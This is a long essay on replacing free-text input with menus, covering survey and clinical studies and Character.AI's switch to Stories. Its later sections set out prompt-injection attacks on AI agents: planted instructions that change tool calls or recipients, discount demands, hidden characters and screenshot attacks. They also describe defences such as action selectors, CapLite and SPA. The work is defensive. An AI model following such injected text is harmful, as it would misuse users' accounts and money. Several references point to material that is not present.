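Schuman and Presser reported in 1979 that giving survey respondents a list of answers, instead of letting them use their own words, changed the answers they gave. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 2006) archives data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys, including comparisons of open questions with closed ones.

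A list of options can remind people of something they hadn't considered, or suggest that other answers are unwelcome. Suppose a hotel asks what matters most about a stay and offers price, location, breakfast and quiet. A guest who would have written "friendly staff" may choose location instead. The hotel then concludes that its guests care about location, partly because the form listed it.

The order of a list can also affect what people choose. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed and tested a theory of why people's answers change when a survey presents the same options in a different order. An operator that puts its most profitable extra at the top of a menu may therefore sell more of it without learning anything about what guests prefer. Shuffling the options would spread this effect across them but would make a long menu harder to search.

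These results apply more to some input fields than others. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) separates factual questions, which have a true answer at least in theory, from non-factual questions, such as those about opinions. A menu is unlikely to change a guest's answer about whether they need a cot. It could more easily influence a traveller who hasn't decided where to go and has to choose between beach, city and mountains.

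Schuman and Presser acknowledged, in a passage quoted by the design book publisher Rosenfeld Media, that their experiments gave no strong support for the view that open questions are always better. They considered whether investigators could rely entirely on closed questions after enough pilot work, but thought that "total elimination of open questions from survey research would be a serious mistake".

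Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) draws practical advice from the same work. It recommends starting with open questions and testing repeatedly, much as a developer would derive a menu from logged requests. It also recommends including a "don't know" option when the aim is to collect informed opinions. Without that option, people who have no answer have to guess, and software can't tell their guesses from considered choices.

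### What clinicians do when a form doesn't fit

Electronic health records often let a doctor either choose a diagnosis from a standard list or describe it in a note. *Exploring Physicians’ Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* (2025) used interviews and observation to study doctors whose hospital system required more structured recording. Where the structure didn't match the way they worked, filling it in took longer than writing a note. Some were unsure which entry was correct, and they might click quickly through the fields when short of time.

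When doctors click through, they enter values that pass every check but that they may not have meant. The study suggests such habits may explain why doctors distrusted some of the structured data, such as the list of a patient's current problems. For doctors under time pressure, clicking through was an easier workaround than the ones Disney's players used to get around their menus.

Many clinicians avoid structured fields when they can. *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* (2026) tested software that helps clinicians record diagnoses in structured form. Before they had the software, 18 of 39 respondents said they always or usually used problem lists in outpatient clinics, and 10 of 40 said they did so on ward rounds. All seven clinicians the researchers observed in clinics preferred free text.

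Free text saved clinicians effort when they wrote but created work for colleagues who needed the information later. Clinicians recorded information in different ways, so their colleagues had to collect it from several places in the patient's record. A problem list, by contrast, is visible without opening any notes.

In *Primary Care Nurses' Experiences of Structured Documentation* (2025), nurses treating chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, associated a structured template with more comprehensive and safer care. But they sometimes had to look beyond the template when talking with patients and add free text. They considered professional experience important for knowing when to do this.

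These studies mostly show how people behave when they have both structured and free-text fields, and none measured how much clinical information the structured fields lost. A hotel guest whose form has no text box can't add a sentence when none of the options fits, and may know less than a nurse about which missing details matter.

### Character.AI's replacement for open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them created by other users. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. They made up about 10% of its 20 million users, or roughly two million people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

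Character.AI made the change to protect young users and did not present it as a defence against prompt injection. Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. One came from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide after months of conversations with its characters. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, describes finding safeguards that failed and many chatbots devoted to suicide.

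The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Better filters alone wouldn't have answered that concern, so the company limited the conversations to two hours a day and then removed them.

From 25 November, users under 18 could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. They could also read their old conversations, as *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (2025) notes.

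The main replacement was Stories, a format for illustrated interactive fiction. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* explains that a user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the system generate one. The user then chooses what happens at each branch of the plot. The reviewer in TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* had three choices at each fixed point and found this "a bit restrictive".

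Users write the premise in Stories, which would have been an obvious gap if Character.AI had designed the feature to prevent injection. It matters less for the company's actual purpose, because writing a premise doesn't require a long, private conversation with a character.

Some teenagers took the loss of open-ended chat badly. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." But *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* (2025) reports that reactions on Reddit were mixed.

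Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, supported Character.AI's ban on open chats for teens, but warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* (2025) that some young people might need help after suddenly losing a chatbot they were attached to. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for families, wanted a more gradual withdrawal and more support for users in distress. Other safety advocates were unconvinced by Stories, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025).

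The ban also ended uses that had little to do with dependence. *How do teens use AI companions?* (Business Standard, 2026) describes researchers' analysis of 2,236 posts by people aged 13 to 17 in Character.AI's official Discord community. Of these users, 59% had made their own characters. One had written a three-book saga through conversations with characters, and another had created a troupe of travelling performers. Some used familiar fictional characters for comfort or a pep talk before a test.

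People who post in a fan community are probably more enthusiastic than the average user, so this sample can't show how common such projects were. It does show a kind of loss that a longer menu wouldn't repair. A hotel guest who gets the right room doesn't mind how they asked for it, but the teenager writing a saga wanted to do the writing. Picking among three plot developments might be a poor substitute for that, even if it produced a better story.

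Coverage is also a misleading measure of success here, because the company wanted to end some of the uses teenagers valued. A Stories menu that recreated every private conversation would have preserved those uses.

The restriction also depends on knowing who is under 18, because any minor the system mistakes for an adult keeps the text box. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warns that users can easily enter a false date of birth. Character.AI also planned to identify minors from their conversations and connected social media accounts.

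In August 2026, OpenAI instead introduced a version of its chatbot for teenagers with additional safety protections, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). This keeps more of the uses that Character.AI gave up, but relies more on those protections working.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while continuing to operate. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), so the filing doesn't show whether replacing chat with Stories helped or hurt the business.

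The planned sale shows one advantage of collecting less text. The company's privacy policy allows it to disclose users' chat transcripts in connection with a sale. Brinsa reports a $10 million bid for a package that includes chat histories in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (2026). A buyer would learn much less about a teenager from a list of plot choices than from months of private messages.

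### When buttons are easier than writing

Users may also prefer a menu for practical reasons. In *Understanding the user experience of customer service chatbots*, Haugeland, Følstad and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 35 people to versions of a chatbot in which they either mainly chose from predefined answers or mainly wrote their own. The results suggested that buttons made the chatbot more useful and enjoyable without making it seem less human.

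*User interactions with chatbot interfaces vs. Menu-based interfaces* (Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres, 2022) reports that people using a chatbot felt less in control and had to make more mental effort than people using a menu, which reduced their satisfaction. The study tested the common claim that chatbots give customers a more personal experience than menus.

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Customer-service chatbots of that period often tried to match each sentence to a short list of purposes and failed if the wording was unusual. People who have to keep rephrasing a request such as "I want to change my flight" will prefer a button. Current language models understand such requests far more reliably, so buttons have probably lost part of their advantage. Comparable experiments with the models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

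However well a system understands language, users may still not know what it can do. A guest looking at an empty text box may not know that the hotel can provide a cot, whereas a menu would list it. Developers often put example requests next to the box, but Yeh, Wu and Chang (2022) point out that examples don't readily show the limits of what a chatbot can do. A guest who reads "Ask for a cot or a late check-out" still doesn't know whether to ask for airport transport. A complete menu would show whether it is available, as long as the menu is short enough to read.

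Menus can save time on common requests, because two taps are quicker than typing a sentence, especially on a phone. A user with an unusual request loses that advantage, because they have to read the whole list before finding that nothing fits.

### Language, disability and unforeseen needs

A menu can help someone who reads a language well but finds it hard to write. It can also help people who don't know the language at all, if the developer translates it. Apart from the hotel names, the audited booking form has 26 phrases, so ten more languages would require 260 translations. The software would send the model the same value whether a guest chose "needs a cot" in Polish or in English. But a menu available only in English may exclude a guest who could have written to a language model in Polish.

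Most people seem able to answer an open question in a survey. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) examined the concern that such questions test people's ability to express themselves rather than their views. Almost everyone in the surveys Geer studied gave an answer, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question. But answering a survey is a different task from typing a request, so this is weak evidence about people who find typing or spelling difficult.

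Replacing free text with menus and forms affects disabled people differently, depending on how they use a computer. Someone with dyslexia may be glad to avoid spelling but struggle to read a long list. Someone who can't use their hands may find it easier to dictate a sentence than to work through a form. Screen readers, which read the page aloud to blind users, work with standard web menus but may not work with badly built custom ones.

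Some people with severe physical impairments operate a computer with a single switch. The software highlights one option after another, and the person presses the switch when it reaches the right one. With 160 options in one list, this takes about 80 steps on average. If the options are divided into 16 groups of ten and the person picks a group first, the average falls to 14. Writing a sentence this way would require a separate selection for almost every letter, so a well-organised menu can be much faster.

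A well-organised menu doesn't help if the right option is missing. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 logged requests come from disabled guests, and the 20-option menu covers 12 of those 40 requests. Coverage is then 30% for this group and 83% for everyone else, a difference that the overall figure of 81% doesn't show.

Ranking options by frequency would do little to correct this. If the other 28 requests are of 20 different kinds, adding an option for each kind would raise overall coverage from 81% to 83.8%, while adding the 20 next most common options instead could raise it to 86%. A developer who looked only at overall coverage would choose the second set, and most of the disabled guests would still be unable to say what they need. Measuring coverage separately for each group would reveal the problem, but the website may not know which guests are disabled, and asking would mean collecting sensitive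 information.

The log may omit the needs of people who couldn't use the old text box or who assumed the hotel couldn't help. Testing the form with disabled users before launch can uncover some of these needs.

Other needs depend on circumstances that nobody anticipated. A grandmother raising two children may have to choose between "parent" and "not travelling with family". A guest who uses a breathing machine overnight may need to know whether there is a socket by the bed. Such users need a way to reach a person. If the only alternative to the menu is a phone line, a deaf guest whose request is not on the menu may have no way to make it.

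## How can a system accept some free text without letting it decide actions?

A system can accept a guest's written request for something that isn't on the menu if it limits what the text can affect. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that follow one rule: once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can follow this rule with current models, so each design limits what the agent can do. Two of the six suit public services, where the person typing may be the attacker.

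### Letting the text select an action

In the action-selector pattern, the user writes freely, but the model can only choose from actions the developer has defined. A shop's chatbot might only be able to show a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings or open the payment settings. If a customer writes "I can't get in since I changed my phone", the model picks the password settings and ordinary code opens them. The model never receives the result, so nothing an action retrieves can influence what the model does next.

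A customer who writes "delete every account" can still trigger only one of the three actions. As with a menu, an attacker can choose any action on the list, so each one must be safe to offer to anyone who can reach the chatbot.

Some actions also have parameters that the model fills in, such as an order number, and an attacker could supply someone else's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking for the customer's credentials at that point, or limiting the session to the customer's own data. They also consider an attacker who tricks an honest customer into pasting in a hostile message. That message might cause the system to cancel the customer's order, so actions like cancellation need confirmation even though they are on the list of allowed actions.

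Mapping free text to a fixed set of options saves users from searching a menu for the right one, but it doesn't add any options. In one version, the developer lists approved requests, and software measures how close each message is in meaning to the nearest one. This version wrongly blocks legitimate requests that resemble nothing on the list. An attacker can write a message that scores as similar to an approved request, but then only the approved request runs.

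A topic filter is much weaker, although its output is also low-cardinality. A filter for furniture questions, for example, outputs only yes or no, but it passes each accepted message on to the main model. An attacker can put a question about sofas and an unrelated instruction in the same message. If the filter accepts it, the main model receives both.

### Deleting the user's words before the model replies

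An action selector gives prepared responses, but a shop may want a model to write the answer. The context-minimisation pattern allows this by removing the user's message first. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The system works as follows:

1. The model turns the message into a database query for the latest offers.
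2. The software runs the query and deletes the message from the model's context.
3. The model writes a reply from the query results.

The demand for a discount is no longer in the model's input when the model writes the price, as long as the software doesn't resend the message in a later turn.

An attacker can still influence whatever the model produced before the deletion. The paper describes a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, searches a database and puts the answer into plain language. Deleting the patient's message leaves the summary, which can carry an instruction into the final step. A stricter version deletes the summary too, but then the reply can't respond to anything the patient said. A third option restricts the summary to fixed fields with no open text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to keep most of the chatbot's usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid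 format. They don't test this, and the bug-fixing experiment showed how much a rigid format can lose.

A user can also do harm by controlling which text the model selects. Another of their chatbots answers questions about medicines by showing passages from the official leaflet. A user can word a question so that the model leaves out the passage on who shouldn't take the drug. The answer is then dangerous even though every sentence in it is accurate. The developer could prevent this by having code always display that passage.

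### CapLite and the values that only the user can supply

When an agent works for a trusted user, the hostile text usually arrives in emails and web pages. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, let the agent read such text but restrict what it can change in a tool call. Ordinary code uses the tool's schema to sort the arguments of every tool that changes something into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Where the value can come from |
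|---|---|---|
| Authority | Recipient, account, amount, web address | The user's request, or a value the user confirms |
| Control | Enum or Boolean, such as a sharing permission | The plan, or a retrieved value that also appears in the request |
| Temporal | Date or time | The request or untrusted data |
| Free text | Subject or body of a message | A model that may have read untrusted data |

An argument that fits none of the other classes counts as authority, so an unfamiliar field gets the strictest treatment.

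Suppose a user writes, "Send the notes from Monday's meeting to priya@example.com." CapLite handles this as follows:

1. A planner reads only the request and the tool descriptions. It commits to sending one email to that address and leaves the body blank.
2. The model looks up the notes with tools that can only read.
3. The model writes the body.
4. Ordinary code checks that the address exactly matches one in the request, then sends the email.

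An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a second email or change the recipient. The match has to be exact, so a request that mentions £100 doesn't authorise a payment of £1.

The instruction can still change what Priya reads. It might insert a malicious link or a false account number into an email that Priya would have reason to trust because it came from a colleague. Dates are open to attack too. Xu and colleagues had a language model label 79 tool arguments independently, and 17 of the arguments it considered security-relevant had been classed by CapLite's rules as temporal or control. These included the dates of events, reservations and transactions, so an attacker might be able to move a booking to the wrong week.

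The team tested CapLite on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. These are the averages, with CaMeL for comparison:

| | Undefended | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks out of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 | 0 |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 59.4% | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 | 17,100 |

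The zero result covers only attacks whose goal requires a tool call. Xu and colleagues left out an attack that asks the agent to include a certain sentence in its final answer, because CapLite isn't designed to stop it. In the example they show, CapLite repeated the attacker's sentence.

In a smaller test with eight models, removing the final check let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed, and the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks rose by 5.6 percentage points. Allowing the planner to add actions after reading the retrieved data let 53 attacks succeed.

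Xu and colleagues attribute most of the lost tasks to poor planning by small models. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the plan had missing or wrong actions. The form of the plan probably matters too, because a CapLite plan can't repeat an action for every item found or choose an action based on what an email says. Qwen3.5-9B was capable of most of the tasks, completing 93.8% undefended, but it completed only 27.8% with CapLite.

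### Plans built from typed steps

*SPA* allows both loops and branches, while still fixing the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner builds it from six kinds of step:

- retrieve a result from an earlier request
- call a tool
- have a quarantined model turn text into data that matches a schema
- display something to the user
- follow one of two branches
- repeat some steps for each item in a list

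Ordinary code checks the finished plan and either runs it exactly as written or stops. The planner never makes a second plan, because error messages and tool results could influence it.

A user might ask the agent to pay an invoice if it is under £500. The plan fetches the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount as a number, and calls the payment tool only if that number is below 500. Text in the invoice can't add another payment, but a false amount can determine whether this one is made.

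*SPA* therefore gives every value a trust label, as FIDES does. The extracted number keeps the invoice's untrusted label, and so does every step inside the branch. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan. Unlike FIDES, *SPA* makes no exception for Booleans, and a value drawn from untrusted text remains untrusted however few values its field allows.

This strictness prevents the system from completing many tasks. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed plans without label checks completed 53.0% of tasks and let only four of 949 attacks (0.4%) succeed. Adding the checks reduced the attack success rate to 0.0% but also cut completed tasks by almost half, to 29.0%.

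The test probably understates the value of the checks because its attack mostly relies on injected instructions, whereas an attacker could replace the account number on an invoice without changing the plan. The paper suggests recovering some of the lost tasks by endorsing particular values after an explicit check.

The team also split the same tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which the agent could reuse earlier results. The planner received a description of each stored result but not its contents. The label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, and the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.3% to 0.2%. In two of the remaining successful attacks, the checker had already rejected the plan, so the benchmark may have counted them wrongly.

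CapLite and *SPA* both assume the user is honest. That assumption fails at a refund desk, where a dishonest customer could ask for £5,000. CapLite would treat this as an amount the user had authorised.

### Working through a refund request

Suppose an online shop wants to automate refunds but still let customers explain what went wrong. One customer used a £10 voucher towards a £40 kettle, which arrived with a cracked lid.

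1. The customer logs in and picks the kettle from a list of their own 12 orders. The server checks that the order belongs to them.
2. They pick "arrived damaged" from five reasons, the last of which is "something else".
3. They write a comment: "Only the lid is cracked. Could you just send a new one?" The software stores it where staff can read it but no model can.
4. Ordinary code checks the return period and any earlier refunds, then calculates a maximum of £30.
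5. The software pays if the shop's rules settle the case. Otherwise, a member of staff reads the comment and decides.
6. A model writes a polite reply from the reason and the outcome, and code inserts the amount.

The order and reason together allow 60 possible requests, or 5.9 bits. The comment can carry far more information, but if someone writes "approve £5,000" in it, that text can only influence a person, and the code would still cap the payment at £30.

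A customer can falsely claim that a kettle arrived damaged, but they could tell the same lie in a chat or over the phone. If the shop asks for a photograph, a person should look at it, since images can also contain text.

This is how the design compares with a full chat and a pure menu:

| | Full chat | Pure menu | Menu with a comment for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Almost anything a customer can describe | Only the listed reasons | Listed reasons automatically, the rest through staff |
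| What an injection could cause | A false promise, or an undeserved refund if the model sets the amount | Nothing through this form | Nothing, unless staff give the comment to another model |
| Staff work | Reviewing conversations and correcting false promises | Answering customers who contact the shop another way | Reading comments and deciding unusual cases |

The full chat becomes much safer if it has to use the same refund code. An injection could still make the model promise £5,000, but the shop would pay at most £30. The false promise could cause a dispute. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn of "screenshot attacks", in which a user gets a chatbot to say something embarrassing and shares the result.

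The shop could also put an action selector in front of the menu. The customer would describe the problem, and a model would suggest an order and a reason, which the customer could correct. The software would delete the description before the model wrote the reply. Customers would get some of the convenience of a chat, and the refund code would still receive one of the same 60 requests.

This saves little staff time if staff read every comment before the shop pays. If they read only those marked "something else", the customer with the cracked lid gets £30 instead of the new lid they asked for. A tick box labelled "Please read my comment first" would solve this with one more bit of input. Some customers would tick it unnecessarily, so the shop would need to monitor the length of the queue.

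### Handing the request to a person

The paper's medical chatbot sends a case to a doctor when its database has no suitable answer. This covers symptoms the developer didn't anticipate, but only if the doctor receives more detail than the fixed fields contain. Otherwise, the doctor is missing the same information as the model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a doctor to notice an obviously malicious instruction in the patient's text. The text can also contain characters that a model processes but a person can't see. If a model then rewrites the doctor's answer with that text still in its context, the patient could change what the doctor appears to have said. The shop can avoid this risk by sending staff replies exactly as written. Staff also shouldn't paste comments into their own assistants, because that would recreate the problem with the hotel's staff notes.

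A dishonest customer may choose "something else" because they expect a person to be easier to persuade than a rule, so the £30 limit should apply to staff as well. If the shop wants staff to offer more as a goodwill gesture, it can set a separate limit for that in code.

### Asking for confirmation without wearing people out

Confirmation helps when the person confirming would object to a bad action. A customer can catch a wrong order before requesting a refund, but a dishonest one will confirm a refund they don't deserve. The shop therefore needs its own staff to approve exceptional payments.

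People may also approve a harmful request because they are tired of answering requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that reviewers can become overloaded and may not read requests they find annoying. They draw on earlier research into mental fatigue and app notifications, and don't measure how often people wrongly approve an agent's actions. An agent that answers questions from a database may run several queries for each question, so asking for approval of every query would soon become impractical.

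Even careful reviewers can miss an attack. A coding agent might add a harmless-looking reference to a malicious software package, and the user might install the package later when the program fails to run. Checking an email by voice is also harder than reading it on a screen.

CapLite asks for confirmation less often because it needs it only when a required value isn't in the user's request. This happened in 123 (about 12%) of the 1,046 tasks it failed when there was no attack. Nobody was available to answer during the tests, so these tasks counted as failures. In one of them, the user had described a Slack channel without naming it. When the team added a simulated user who knew the right channel, the agent finished the task after one confirmation. A real user might approve the wrong channel, and the experiment can't measure how often that would happen.

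Approvals are also safer when they specify the exact content of an action. Dongol models an agent that asks permission to send an email without fixing what it says. An injected instruction can use that permission first to send private data to the attacker, and the system then blocks the reply that the user meant to approve. If the user approves the exact message, the attacker can't put different data in it. Timing can still leak a little information, because an injected copy of the approved message may arrive earlier than the real one would have. An attacker who measures this can learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

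These proofs cover leaks of private data by agents with a fixed plan, not unwanted actions such as an undeserved refund. It is still sensible for staff to approve the exact refund. Code should write the approval request from the values it is about to use, such as "Refund £30 to the card ending 4821 for order 1042". If a model wrote it, an injection could make the description differ from the payment. The shop can pay routine refunds automatically and ask staff to approve only the exceptions.
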